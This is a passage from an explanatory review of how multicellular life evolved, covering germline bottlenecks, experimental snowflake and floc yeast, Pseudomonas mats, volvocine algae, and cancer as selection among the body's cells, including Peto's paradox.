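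*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (2024) tested whether single-cell bottlenecks and an early germline are associated with greater complexity. Organisms with an early germline had more cell types but not more cells. Those with a single-cell bottleneck in every generation had no more cells or cell types than organisms that can reproduce by splitting. An early germline may therefore help bodies become complex for developmental reasons as well as by reducing conflict, perhaps because fewer cells have to stay able to become any cell type.

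### Bodies without these safeguards

Plants set aside a germline later than most familiar animals do. The growing tip of a shoot produces stems and leaves for months or years, and later flowers, so a mutation in the tip can enter the seeds. Two things limit the damage. A tree's branches are partly self-sustaining, so a branch full of harmful mutants may grow badly and set few seeds. Each seed also normally starts from one cell. A plant that spreads by runners skips this single-cell stage, so a new plant can inherit a mixture of mutant and normal cells.

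Many animals also lack an early germline. Sponges, *Hydra* and planarian flatworms keep cells throughout life that can become either germline or soma. *Hydra* buds off new individuals, and some planarians reproduce only by splitting, so their offspring start from many cells. Such planarians have been kept in laboratories for decades and seem to function as well as sexual ones. Asexual populations carry more mitochondrial diversity within each worm, which gives selection between cells more to act on, but biologists have rarely looked for the effects of that selection.

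The clearest example of noncancerous cheating in an animal is in *Botryllus*, a sea squirt whose colonies can fuse. After fusion, some strains stop contributing to the shared body and persist only as stem cells in the blood and cells in the gonads. Fusion mixes lineages much as it does in *Neurospora*, and a strain with access to the shared gonads can reproduce without building a body.

Howe and colleagues conclude that the potential for conflict within animals is normal but that open conflict appears rare. An occasional sexual generation may be enough to restore clonality, and bodies have other ways to control their cells. The evidence therefore does not show that a complex animal needs both a bottleneck in every generation and an early germline.

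### Competition in the testis

Even strict separation leaves the germ cells to compete among themselves. Women are born with all their eggs, but men make sperm throughout adult life from stem cells that keep dividing. Neville and colleagues, who found that some mutations help these stem cells spread, compared the share of sperm that carry a likely disease-causing mutation with what mutation alone would produce:

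| | Age 30 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from mutation alone | 0.73% | 1.6% |
| Observed | 2% | 4.5% |
| Sperm with a known mutation that helps stem cells spread | 0.5% | 2.6% |

The last row only partly overlaps with the others, because about a third of these helpful mutations did not meet the researchers' criteria for causing disease. Selection may also not account for the whole excess. On average, 3.3% of sperm from the men in the study carried a likely disease-causing mutation. Mutation alone explained 1.2 percentage points of this and known selected mutations explained 1.1, leaving 1.0 unexplained. Undiscovered genes under selection may account for much of the rest.

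The testis still limits this competition better than many tissues do. In the skin, oesophagus and lining of the womb, often 30–50% of cells carry mutations that help them spread, compared with 1–3% of sperm in middle-aged and older men. Mutations also accumulate about eight times more slowly in sperm than in blood. Neville and colleagues suggest that the low mutation rate, combined with the narrow tubes in which sperm develop, restricts the mutant clones.

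Because of the single-cell bottleneck, a child who inherits one of the mutations that get through has it in every cell. If the child is a son, all his stem cells carry the mutation, so there are no normal ones for it to outcompete and only the harm remains. If new copies of a harmful dominant mutation arise at a rate *u* per generation and each carrier loses a fraction *s* of its offspring, the mutation's frequency settles near *u*/*s*. Competition in the testis that raises *u* tenfold therefore makes the mutation ten times as common, but does not let it take over the population.

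Neville and colleagues examined 31 genes in which sperm carry unusually many disabling mutations. In 27 of these genes, such mutations are rarer than expected in the general population, so selection between people removes them. In the other four, they are more common than expected, probably because the testis supplies them faster than this selection can remove them.

### Why bottlenecks evolved

The bottleneck may not have first evolved for the benefits it has today. It could instead be a by-product of sex, since two gametes always fuse into one cell. But *Testing the coordination hypothesis* (2024) notes that some asexual species, including the Amazon molly (a fish), several weevils and many flowering plants, also reproduce through single cells. These species descend from sexual ancestors and may have kept the single-cell stage from them. Asexual reproduction through single cells in algae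 and ciliates is harder to explain this way.

Another possible reason for a single-celled stage is that releasing one cell leaves the parent group nearly intact. A group of eight cells can divide into two groups of four, or release one cell and remain a group of seven. If larger groups survive or reproduce much better, releasing one cell can be the better strategy. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* (2017) describes a mathematical model in which this advantage alone often favours a single-celled stage, even without conflict or harmful mutations. Single cells may also disperse more easily.

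Bottlenecks could also help cells coordinate, because cells that share a genome and a developmental history respond to signals in compatible ways. Fisher and colleagues consider this an explanation of how cells cooperate, which is compatible with relatedness explaining why selection favours cooperation. Poor coordination alone would not explain the results in *Neurospora*, because it should harm all the partners, whereas the cheaters gained at the ancestor's expense.

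A bottleneck also exposes harmful mutations to selection, whether or not they help a cell cheat. But in Walker and colleagues' control, clones that could not fruit hardly increased when there were no fruiting bodies to exploit, so a build-up of harmful mutations alone cannot explain why these clones spread in the original experiment.

The experiments show that clonal growth protects existing cooperation, but they provide little evidence about how bottlenecks began. The model and the experiments are compatible, since a single-celled stage could have evolved because it kept parents large or helped offspring disperse, and suppressed cheating as a by-product. A bottleneck also does not require single-celled offspring. In snowflake yeast, a laboratory strain that grows in branching clusters, a cluster breaks at the link between two cells, so all the cells in the detached branch descend from one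 cell.

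## Multicellularity evolved in the laboratory and in volvocine algae

Researchers evolved multicellular snowflake yeast from single-celled baker's yeast by selecting for yeast that sinks quickly, and they have followed its evolution for about 5,000 generations. Other experiments have produced groups by letting separate cells stick together or by letting cheaters found new groups. The volvocine green algae provide a natural comparison because their living species range from single cells to bodies with thousands of cells.

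### Yeast selected for sinking

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, started ten populations from one single-celled strain. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium. After a week they replaced the wait with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to be transferred.

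After 60 transfers, branching clusters dominated all ten populations. Under selection for sinking, they were 34% fitter than single cells. Without it, they seemed to be about 10% less fit, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. Even so, no single-celled strain took over when the researchers stopped the selection and kept three populations going for another 35 transfers.

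Yeast cells can also form clumps by sticking to cells they meet. To find out which process formed the clusters, the researchers separated them into single cells with an enzyme and filmed the cells for 16 hours. Each cell grew into a new cluster by dividing, and separate cells never joined.

In *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015) looked for the genetic cause. A yeast cell reproduces by growing a bud, which normally detaches when the cell switches on enzymes that cut the connection. The gene *ACE2* controls many of these enzymes, and it was mutated in five of the ten populations. Deleting *ACE2* from the single-celled ancestor produced snowflake yeast, and restoring one working copy to an evolved strain made it single-celled again. The other five populations had no such mutation, so changes elsewhere in the genome can probably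 have the same effect.

### Growth by branching, reproduction by fracture

Each new cell stays attached to its mother. If all the cells divide at the same time, the number of cells that lie *x* links from the founding cell after *d* doublings is

*d*! / (*x*!(*d* − *x*)!)

A 16-celled cluster therefore has one founding cell, four cells one link away from it, six cells two links away, four cells three links away and one cell four links away. A version of the formula that allows for uneven division closely matched real clusters from strains up to 227 days into the experiment.

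As a cluster grows, its cells push against one another until a link breaks. The links form no loops, so one break splits the cluster in two. The detached branch is multicellular but descends from the single cell at its base, so it has passed through a bottleneck.

This sorts mutants from normal cells. Suppose a mutation arises once in a cluster, and the mutant's descendants now number *m* out of *n* cells. The cluster has *n* − 1 links. Of these, *m* either join two mutants or join the mutant branch to the rest, and breaking any of them releases a piece that contains only mutants. If every link is equally likely to break, the chance of this is

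*m*/(*n* − 1)

If 64 of 256 cells are mutants, each break has a 25% chance of releasing an all-mutant piece. Such pieces are much rarer when a clump sheds random groups of cells. If half the cells in a 16-celled clump are mutants and pieces have up to eight cells, only 0.6% of the possible pieces are all mutant.

Sorting exposes a cheating mutant to selection between clusters and also helps useful mutations spread. Larger cells make a cluster sink faster, but a large cell in a mixed cluster shares that benefit with its small neighbours. Large cells gain the full advantage only when they have a cluster to themselves. In one population, cells became 2.2 times as large between the 14th and 60th transfers. Ratcliff and colleagues conclude that snowflake clusters need no adaptations against cheating, because their shape keeps them nearly clonal.

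Selection soon acted on whole clusters. In the 2012 study, the researchers gave some populations of yeast that already formed clusters 5 minutes to sink, and others 15 or 25. After 35 transfers, the populations with the shortest time sank 20% faster than the others, and their clusters grew to more than twice the ancestral size before reproducing. The 2015 study estimated that inherited differences explained 84% of the variation in size at reproduction. That estimate comes from only two strains, one of which had evolved to be much larger, so it probably overstates how heritable the trait is within a typical population.

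### A thousand days of selection

Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, turned this into a long-term experiment that keeps selecting for larger groups. They varied the yeast's use of oxygen, because low oxygen may have limited the size of early organisms. According to *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*, only the lines that grew without oxygen had formed clusters visible to the naked eye after 600 rounds of selection, or roughly 3,000 generations. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports an increase in cluster size of up to 20,000-fold.

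These lines evolved rod-shaped cells in place of oval ones. Rod-shaped cells form longer branches that become entangled, and the clusters went from weaker than gelatin to as strong as wood. Entanglement may also weaken the bottleneck. A branch can stay caught in the cluster after its link breaks, so a piece that later comes off could include several branches that do not share a recent founding cell.

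The lines also doubled their genomes, from two sets of chromosomes to four. Tong, Datta and Ratcliff (2025) report that yeast with four sets arose within the first 50 days and persisted in ten populations for the next 950, although such genomes are unstable. Because cells with four sets are larger and longer, they form larger clusters, so selection for size can maintain the doubled genome. Only a tiny fraction of genome duplications are thought to last. In Quanta Magazine's *Genome Duplication Is a Radical Evolutionary Gamble* (2026), Ratcliff says that duplication is an easy way to produce heritable variation that evolution can put to new uses.

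### The dispute over cell death

Some cells in a snowflake cluster die by *apoptosis*, in which a cell activates its own destruction. Clusters from the first few weeks of the 2012 experiment had few dying cells. After 60 transfers, the strains that sank fastest had the highest proportion of dying cells, though never more than about 2%. Ratcliff and colleagues interpreted this as a simple division of labour. A dead cell makes a weak link, so a large cluster can break into more, smaller pieces, which grow faster.

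Three observations fit this interpretation. Between the 14th and 60th transfers, the size of the pieces fell from 40% to less than 20% of the parent cluster. Among pieces with any dead cells, 76% had a dead cell at the point of separation, against 6% expected by chance. When the researchers induced more cell death in the earlier strain with acetate, its pieces shrank to less than 30% of the parent. If the researchers are right, the dying cells give up their own reproduction to help their clones.

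Duran-Nebreda and Solé (2014), in *Emergence of multicellularity in a model of cell growth, death and aggregation*, proposed that the deaths could be a side effect of cluster size. In their simulation, cells release waste and die when too much collects around them. The only trait that could evolve was the chance that a daughter cell stays attached, yet deaths rose sharply once clusters passed a certain size, and 91% of deaths occurred in the central quarter of the cluster. Duran-Nebreda and Solé did not rule out adaptation, since selection could later increase a death rate that began this way.

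Pentz (2019), in *Exploring the Ecological and Evolutionary Consequences of Clonal and Aggregative Development*, tested the waste hypothesis by restoring *ACE2* to snowflake strains. This made them single-celled, with no cluster where waste could collect.

| Strain | Dying cells when grown as clusters | Dying cells when grown as single cells |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days of selection | 0.48% | 0.45% |
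| After 60 days of selection | 1.90% | 1.61% |

The later strain kept most of its higher death rate, so crowding cannot be the main cause. Pentz notes that this was one lineage and that waste may matter in others.

Ratcliff and colleagues found no measurable relationship between cluster size and cell death among clusters of the same strain, but Duran-Nebreda and Solé, and later Pentz, interpreted the same measurements as showing that death increases with size. Pentz attributes the increase to age, because a cluster sheds young branches and keeps its old centre, and older cells were more likely to be dying.

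The adaptive explanation also has a difficulty, because the experiment favours large clusters and cell death breaks them up. Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014), in *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, showed how breaking up could still benefit clusters. After 12 rounds of division, an unbroken cluster would have 794 cells within four links of its centre, but there is room for at most 729. Cells in the crowded interior can no longer divide, and their attachments stop them moving outwards. Clusters that break more often avoid this crowding and can end up with more cells in total.

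The higher death rate is therefore inherited in at least one lineage and has a plausible benefit. None of these studies competed two strains that differed only in their death rate, which would be the most direct test of whether selection favoured it.

### Groups formed by cells coming together

*Floc* yeast forms clumps when cells with sticky surface proteins meet. A clump can form in seconds, which is an advantage over snowflake yeast, whose clusters grow by branching over many cell divisions. In *Ecological Advantages and Evolutionary Limitations of Aggregative Multicellular Development*, Pentz, Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues (2020) compared the two by engineering both from the same ancestor. They deleted *ACE2* to make snowflake yeast and switched on *FLO1*, a gene for a sticky protein, to make floc.

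Floc did better than snowflake yeast on both measures that matter in the experiment. It had a 35% advantage during growth, when it lives mostly as single cells, and sank 2.5 times as fast. Yet when the researchers mixed the two, snowflake yeast won at every starting proportion. It eliminated floc in ten days after starting at 2.5% of the population.

Floc usually excludes single cells that lack the sticky protein, but snowflake clusters got caught in the clumps, where floc cells glued them together. Snowflake yeast made up a larger share of the big clumps than of the whole population. Its share of the population still fell during growth each day, but rose by more during settling. Clumps of both types sank faster than either type alone, so floc was building fast-sinking groups that mainly carried its competitor.

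Floc could in principle avoid this by binding only to its own clones. Pentz and colleagues modelled such a "choosy" strain and found that while it is rare, it meets few partners and forms small clumps that sink too slowly. In the model it beat snowflake yeast only if it already made up more than about 60% of the population, and it could not invade ordinary floc from low numbers. Such choosiness would be a form of policing, since it keeps exploiters out. The model may help explain why *Dictyostelium* and the myxobacteria, which also gather from separate cells, are fairly permissive about which cells they join.

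Pentz (2019) selected for fast sinking in 40 populations of yeast, from five wild strains whose cells naturally stick together in clumps. Snowflake yeast evolved and became dominant in 36 of them within 155 days. Snowflake yeast therefore did not succeed in the earlier experiment only because it was easier to evolve than stickiness.

In another experiment, engineered floc and snowflake yeast evolved separately for 24 weeks. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that floc became 12 times faster at sinking and snowflake yeast only 1.3 times faster. But Pentz's fitness analysis found that floc had gained mainly during growth, which benefits individual cells, while snowflake yeast had gained during settling, which benefits clusters. Snowflake yeast had also accumulated more mutations that slow cell growth but may help the cluster.

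Branching growth does not keep free riders out of a group whose cells are also sticky. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same kind of selection on a distant relative, the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*. All ten populations evolved clusters within about 70 generations. The clusters grew by branching but could also clump, and single cells survived as free riders by sticking to them. As in *Neurospora*, a clonal start does not help much if unrelated cells can join later.

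### Cheaters as founders of new groups

In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues reported an experiment in which cheaters became part of the life cycle. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally lives as single cells. In still liquid, mutants that make a glue stay together and form a mat at the surface. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of clonal multicellular life cycles* reports that this gives them exclusive access to oxygen. Cheaters, mutants that no longer make glue, then arise inside the mat. They grow faster because they don't use resources to make glue, and as they spread, the mat weakens and eventually collapses.

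The researchers let mats compete to leave offspring under two regimes. In one, they discarded the cheaters and founded each new mat from glue-makers. In the other, they founded it from cheaters, whose descendants had to mutate back into glue-makers before a mat could form. Under the second regime, mats evolved a genetic switch that rapidly changed cells between the two types. These mats also became better at leaving offspring even as their cells became worse at growing alone. Neither change occurred under the regime that removed cheaters.

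Cheaters found the next mat, but they are produced only if the present mat survives long enough, so the regime gave them a shared fate with the glue-makers. The model in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Tuning of Proto-Developmental Life Cycles* supports the evolution of switching, because it shows that selection strongly favours rapid switching between types if each changes the environment in a way that favours the other.

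Hammerschmidt's team described the result as a "decoupling" of the fitness of groups from that of cells. Hammerschmidt later joined Bourrat, Doulcier and others in criticizing the term. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022) argues that the two cannot separate when measured over the same period, because groups consist of cells. The cells evolved a new balance between traits, and a cell that grows slowly in a test tube may still leave more descendants through a successful mat.

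The researchers also decided when mats reproduced and from which cells, so the experiment does not show how such a life cycle would begin in nature. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* suggests that the surroundings could impose it. For example, mats that form around separate reeds in a pond are distinct groups, and when one mat collapses, the offspring of another can colonize its reed.

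### From *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*

The volvocine algae became multicellular roughly 200 million years ago. Their living members show several degrees of complexity:

| Alga | Typical number of cells | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | None |
| *Gonium* | 8 or 16 | None, since every cell reproduces |
| *Eudorina* | 16 or 32 | Usually none |
| *Pleodorina* | up to 128 | Some cells at the front do not reproduce |
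| *Volvox carteri* | about 2,000 | All but about 16 cells are body cells |

These are living relatives, not successive ancestors, but each colony grows from one cell by division, so its cells are clones.

Division of labour helps a large colony swim. Volvocine cells swim with whip-like flagella, but they cannot keep using them while dividing many times. In *Volvox*, small body cells keep the colony swimming while a few large cells reproduce.

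The gene *regA* keeps the body cells from reproducing. It is active only in those cells, and researchers think it shuts down genes needed to build chloroplasts, so the cell never grows large enough to divide. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* describes mutants whose body cells develop normally at first, then lose their specialization and become reproductive. All known mutants of this type have a defect in *regA*.

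A body cell with a mutation that disables *regA* could therefore gain descendants it would otherwise never have. But every cell in the colonies it founds would carry the mutation. The body cells in these colonies would stop swimming and start reproducing, and in a pond the colonies would tend to sink away from the light.

*regA* probably came from a gene with a different use. *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution* traces it to duplication of the gene *RLS1* in the common ancestor of the Volvocaceae, the family that includes *Eudorina*, *Pleodorina* and *Volvox*. *Chlamydomonas* also has *RLS1*, which may help the cell respond to environmental stress. Aurora Nedelcu and Richard Michod proposed in 2006 that a single cell benefits from pausing growth and reproduction in bad conditions, and that evolution later made this response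 permanent in some cells of a colony. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the related genes and their activity in *Chlamydomonas*.

Sterile body cells have evolved by more than one genetic route. *Astrephomene*, a volvocine alga outside the Volvocaceae, has body cells but no *regA* and no duplicated copies of *RLS1*, so it must have evolved its division of labour separately.

Predators can drive the first step, from single cells to groups. Herron and colleagues (2019), in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, kept five populations of *Chlamydomonas* with *Paramecium*, a single-celled predator that swallows its prey whole. Within about 750 generations, two of the five had evolved multicellular groups, while the populations without predators had not. Some strains formed irregular clusters, and others regularly formed groups of eight cells. The strains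 kept these traits for four years without predators.

Boyd, Rosenzweig and Herron (2018), in *Analysis of motility in multicellular Chlamydomonas reinhardtii evolved under predation*, describe the multicellular groups as cells inside a shared transparent coat. They also point out that this species never had a multicellular ancestor. The change was therefore not a return to an older form. The result makes it more plausible that predators caused the original transition to multicellularity in the volvocine algae, but does not show that they did.

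### The order of events

In snowflake yeast, the mutation that holds cells together also makes each cluster descend from one cell, so groups were clonal from the first step toward multicellularity. Clonal groups probably came early in the volvocine algae too, before *regA*, the gene that now keeps *Volvox* body cells from reproducing, because *Gonium* forms clonal groups but lies outside the family in which the *regA* lineage arose.

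The evidence that policing came later is weaker. *regA* stops a cell from reproducing, but it acts inside that cell and probably spread because division of labour made colonies more successful. It would count as policing only if selection had favoured it partly for preventing selfish reproduction, which nobody has shown. The long-term yeast lines have also undergone intense selection between clusters every day, which would restrain cheaters even without policing. A natural population with weaker selection between groups might need policing sooner.

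Groups that form by aggregation, by contrast, need protection from exploiters immediately, but the model of choosy floc suggests that this protection is hard to evolve while it is rare. The *Pseudomonas* mats show that even a group that starts from one cell can be overrun by its own mutants if it grows large and lasts long enough.

Reciprocity does not appear in any of these systems. Snowflake cells interact with the same neighbours over many divisions, but a mother and her attached daughter are genetically identical apart from new mutations, so neither would gain by punishing the other. Floc cells meet competitors that exploit them, yet they bind to snowflake clusters again the next day. Even the choosy strain in the model would respond to a partner's genotype, regardless of the partner's past behaviour.

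## Cancer and the body's controls on its cells

Some mutations that arise when body cells divide make a cell multiply at its neighbours' expense, and cancer is the most damaging result. Animals limit cancer with several overlapping controls, which respond to a cell's present state or surroundings, not to how it has treated its neighbours in the past.

### Tumours as a product of selection

Natural selection requires that individuals vary in ways that affect their survival or reproduction, and that their offspring inherit these differences. The cells of a body meet these conditions, according to *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025). A mutation that helps a cell survive or divide passes to its daughter cells, so the mutant line takes up a growing share of the tissue. Biologists call this *somatic selection*.

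Whether a mutation helps a cell depends on the mutations the cell already has. The gene *TP53* can make a damaged cell destroy itself, so many new mutations are a disadvantage while *TP53* works. A cell that has lost *TP53* can survive those mutations and collect more. The stage of the tumour matters too. Fast division may be the main advantage early on, and the ability to invade other tissues or evade the immune system may matter more later.

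Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, listed five forms of cooperation that complex bodies need and tumours disrupt. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, added a sixth, cells staying together.

| What body cells normally do | What tumour cells do |
|---|---|
| Limit their division | Keep dividing |
| Die when the body no longer needs them or when they are damaged | Survive |
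| Specialize | Lose their specialization or never acquire it |
| Share oxygen and nutrients | Attract extra blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Maintain the material between cells | Break that material down |
| Stay in their own tissue | Invade other tissues and spread through the body (*metastasis*) |

Complex bodies have evolved independently at least seven times, and Aktipis and colleagues found reports of cancer or similar growths across these lineages. They found cells that had lost their specialization in every form of multicellularity.

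Selection within a tumour can also favour cooperation among its cells. Maley and colleagues note that cancer cells can migrate in clusters, and that tumours with such clusters tend to spread more. Control over the genes inside each cell can fail too. Laplane and colleagues report that transposable elements, which normal body cells keep silent, often become active again in cancers. They also cite a study of nearly 15,000 tissue samples in which 17.1% contained small circles of DNA outside the chromosomes. These circles often carry genes that promote growth, and because they have no centromeres, cell division distributes them at random.

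Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, doubt that a gradual build-up of mutations alone explains cancer. Some stages of the disease have little connection with genetic change, and the surrounding tissue can stop a mutant cell from multiplying. Both points are compatible with somatic selection, since the tissue helps determine which cells do best, but they mean that a count of mutations cannot predict a tumour.

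### How the body limits its cells

Capp et al. (2023) divide the body's defences into those that reduce the number of mutations, such as DNA repair, and those that reduce the advantage a mutant cell gains. The following six controls mainly reduce the advantage.

In most adult tissues, only stem cells and their immediate descendants divide, and they need growth signals from their surroundings. In a tissue that forms a flat sheet, a fast-dividing mutant may also gain nothing until space opens up beside it. Whether a cell can divide therefore depends mostly on where it is. Mutations can mimic the growth signals. In a common type of lung cancer, the mutations that help cells most include changes to *EGFR*, *KRAS* and *BRAF*, genes for proteins that relay these signals. Internal checks can also stop a cell that divides too much or make it destroy itself.

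**Survival signals.** In the early 1990s the biologist Martin Raff proposed that most animal cells need signals from other cells to stay alive, and kill themselves without these signals. A cell that strays into the wrong tissue would therefore tend to die. Koziel, Smigelskaite and colleagues (2013), in *RAF and antioxidants prevent cell death induction after growth factor abrogation*, studied mouse cells that die when their growth factors are removed, and found that an activated form of RAF, a protein in the same signalling pathway as *KRAS*, protected them. The experiment suggests that one mutation can weaken both this control and the control on division.

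Cells can destroy themselves when their DNA is damaged. The trigger is the cell's internal state, so the response is the same whether the cell copied its DNA too quickly or sunlight harmed it. Ågren and colleagues point out that such self-sacrifice can evolve only through kin selection.

**Differentiation.** A cell that specializes usually stops dividing, so specialization can remove a mutant line from a tissue. Ågren and colleagues report that many mutations that promote tumours in mammalian blood stem cells also make those cells more likely to turn into a type that does not divide. Crowding can also make cells specialize. Crowded skin cells in culture do so and leave the dividing layer. *Cell competition* describes skin exposed to ultraviolet light, in which clones with a mutant p53 gene (*TP53* in humans) grow exponentially to several thousand cells and then slow down as they become crowded.

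In the mouse gut and pancreas, normal cells push out neighbours that have an overactive *Ras* gene, according to *Winners take it all*. In *cell competition*, fitter cells kill weaker neighbours as well as outgrowing them, as *Cancer as a Disease of Development Gone Awry* explains. Researchers discovered this in fruit flies with *Minute* mutations, which slow development but still allow normal organs to form. But *Tumour–host interactions in Drosophila* reports that patches of *Minute* cells die when normal cells surround them. A cell's survival therefore depends on its state relative to its neighbours.

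Cell competition does not always favour the body, because cells with too much *Myc*, a gene that promotes growth, can eliminate normal neighbours and spread. It is also unclear how far cell competition evolved as policing, since it helps regulate tissue size in embryos and removes cells that merely grow slowly.

Immune cells can destroy tumour cells that display abnormal molecules, so this control responds to a cell's state. Immune memory makes a second attack on the same molecule faster. It records the molecule, much as a piRNA cluster records the sequence of a transposable element, but not what a particular cell did.

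Maley and colleagues suggest that bodies need such controls because most cells cannot move away from a tumour. In many other kinds of cooperation, partners can leave a cheater, as a client fish leaves a cleaner fish that bites it. The body instead has to detect and remove cheaters where they are.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Several imperfect controls can together be very effective. Suppose a body has 10¹³ cells, and each cell has a 10⁻⁵ chance of having lost a given control. If the losses are independent, about 10¹³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁸ cells lack that control, and about 10³ lack two given controls. The expected number that lack three is 0.01, so only about one body in a hundred would contain such a cell.

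These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence:

| | Cells without control A | Without A and B | Without A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Every loss is ten times as likely | 1 billion | 100,000 | 10 |
| One mutation disables both A and B | 100 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Cells without A multiply until they are a tenth of the body | 1 trillion | 10 million | 100 |

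In the last row, selection multiplies the number of cells that have lost every control by 10,000, although the chance of each loss is unchanged. A control that stops early mutants from multiplying therefore also protects their remaining controls.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Mutant cells multiply even in healthy people. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, sequenced DNA from the lining of the mouth in 1,042 volunteers with a median age of 68. They found 46 genes in which mutations help cells to spread, and about 62,000 such mutations. In older people, 10–20% of the cells carried one, though most of the clones were microscopic. Mutant clones can cover more of the oesophagus. According to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, clones that have spread through selection cover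 less than 10% of its lining in people in their twenties but can cover as much as 80% after 60.

Most of these clones never become cancers, and some mutations that help cells spread do little to cause cancer. Lawson and colleagues estimate that among people aged 65 to 85, about 10% of cells in the mouth lining have such a mutation in the gene *NOTCH1* and about 3% have one in *TP53*. Among head and neck cancers, 16% have mutations in *NOTCH1* and 69% have mutations in *TP53*. A *TP53* mutation therefore seems to bring a cell closer to cancer, while *NOTCH1* mutants seem about as likely as normal cells to become cancerous.

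*NOTCH1* mutations may protect against cancer in the oesophagus. *Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that they are found in more than half of the lining in people over 50 but in only about 10% of oesophageal cancers. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that they impair tumour growth.

Competition from other clones can also limit the spread of a dangerous one. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* reports that cells with a mutant p53 gene normally spread over most of the mouse oesophagus within a year. They covered only 5.5% of it in mice first treated with a chemical found in tobacco smoke, which had filled the tissue with mutant clones. *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports that most new tumours in mice treated this way disappear through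 competition with neighbouring clones.

Such restraint is not policing, because the rival clones spread only through their own advantage. It works as long as the winning clones still form normal tissue. *Cell competition* describes an experiment in which mutant cells replaced the entire lining of the mouse oesophagus, yet the mice were healthy and had no tumours there a year or more later.

The immune system seems to become important later. Mutations in *HLA-A* and *B2M*, which may help cells escape immune attack, are common in head and neck cancers, but Lawson and colleagues found little or no selection for them in the normal mouth lining.

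### Body size and cancer

If every cell carries some risk of becoming cancerous, large and long-lived animals should have more cancer. But humans don't have vastly more cancer than mice, even though they have about 1,000 times as many cells and live about 30 times as long. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out this mismatch in 1977, and biologists call it *Peto's paradox*. The expectation does hold within a species. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people have more cancer, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that larger dog breeds have higher death rates from it.

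The dog data fit a model in which a cell needs four key mutations to become cancerous. If these accumulated independently and at the same rate in every species, the risk of cancer, while small, would be roughly proportional to the number of cells times the fourth power of lifespan. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so their risk would be about 1,000 × 30⁴, or 800 million, times that of mice.

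Slower mutation could account for much of the gap. *From mice to humans* describes a study by Cagan and colleagues of the gut lining in 16 species of mammal. Long-lived species gained fewer mutations per year, and the total at the end of life was similar across species. This would cancel the effect of lifespan, leaving the thousandfold difference in cell number to explain. Under the earlier assumptions, one more independent control would make fully uncontrolled cells 100,000 times rarer, more than enough to offset that difference.

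Elephants may have strengthened an existing control instead. They have about 20 copies of *TP53*, where humans have one. Ågren and colleagues report that elephant cells destroy themselves much more often than human cells after DNA damage. Extra copies probably make the control harder to disable with a single mutation, but finding them in a large animal does not prove they evolved to prevent cancer. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, attribute much of bowhead whales' resistance to a different defence, unusually good DNA maintenance.

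Studies of many species disagree about whether larger ones have more cancer. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used records of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species. The risk of dying of cancer fell by about 3% with each doubling of body mass, but this trend was not statistically significant, and body mass explained less than 1% of the variation between species. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* instead counted tumours in 16,049 animals from 292 species, all examined after death, and found more tumours in heavier species.

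Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, also found more malignant tumours in larger species, using data on 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They concluded that the paradox is false. But they found fewer tumours in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly, and inferred that these lineages had evolved better defences. They estimated that this history reduces malignant tumours in the Asian elephant by 56%, to the level expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

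Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that the puzzle is why cancer increases with body size so much less than we would expect from the number of cells. They point out that Peto never predicted that size would make no difference. Simons (2025) makes the same point in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. This argument is persuasive because Butler and colleagues' own explanation relies on large species having better defences. Compton and colleagues also object that a lineage can change size rapidly by shrinking, which would not require stronger defences.

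Some of the remaining disagreement comes from whether researchers count tumours or deaths from cancer. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven datasets. In mammals, malignant tumours became more common with body mass, but deaths from cancer became less common. Both estimates were very uncertain because the samples were small. If a tenth of a species has tumours, about 12% of samples of 20 animals will include none with tumours. Estimates of the share of Asian elephants with malignant tumours range from 0.4% to 14.6%. The data therefore allow a modest effect of body size on cancer risk, but not the enormous one that equal defences in large and small animals would imply.

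### Cancers that pass between bodies

A tumour normally dies with its host, because its cells cannot enter another body. A few lineages of cancer cells have escaped this shared fate.

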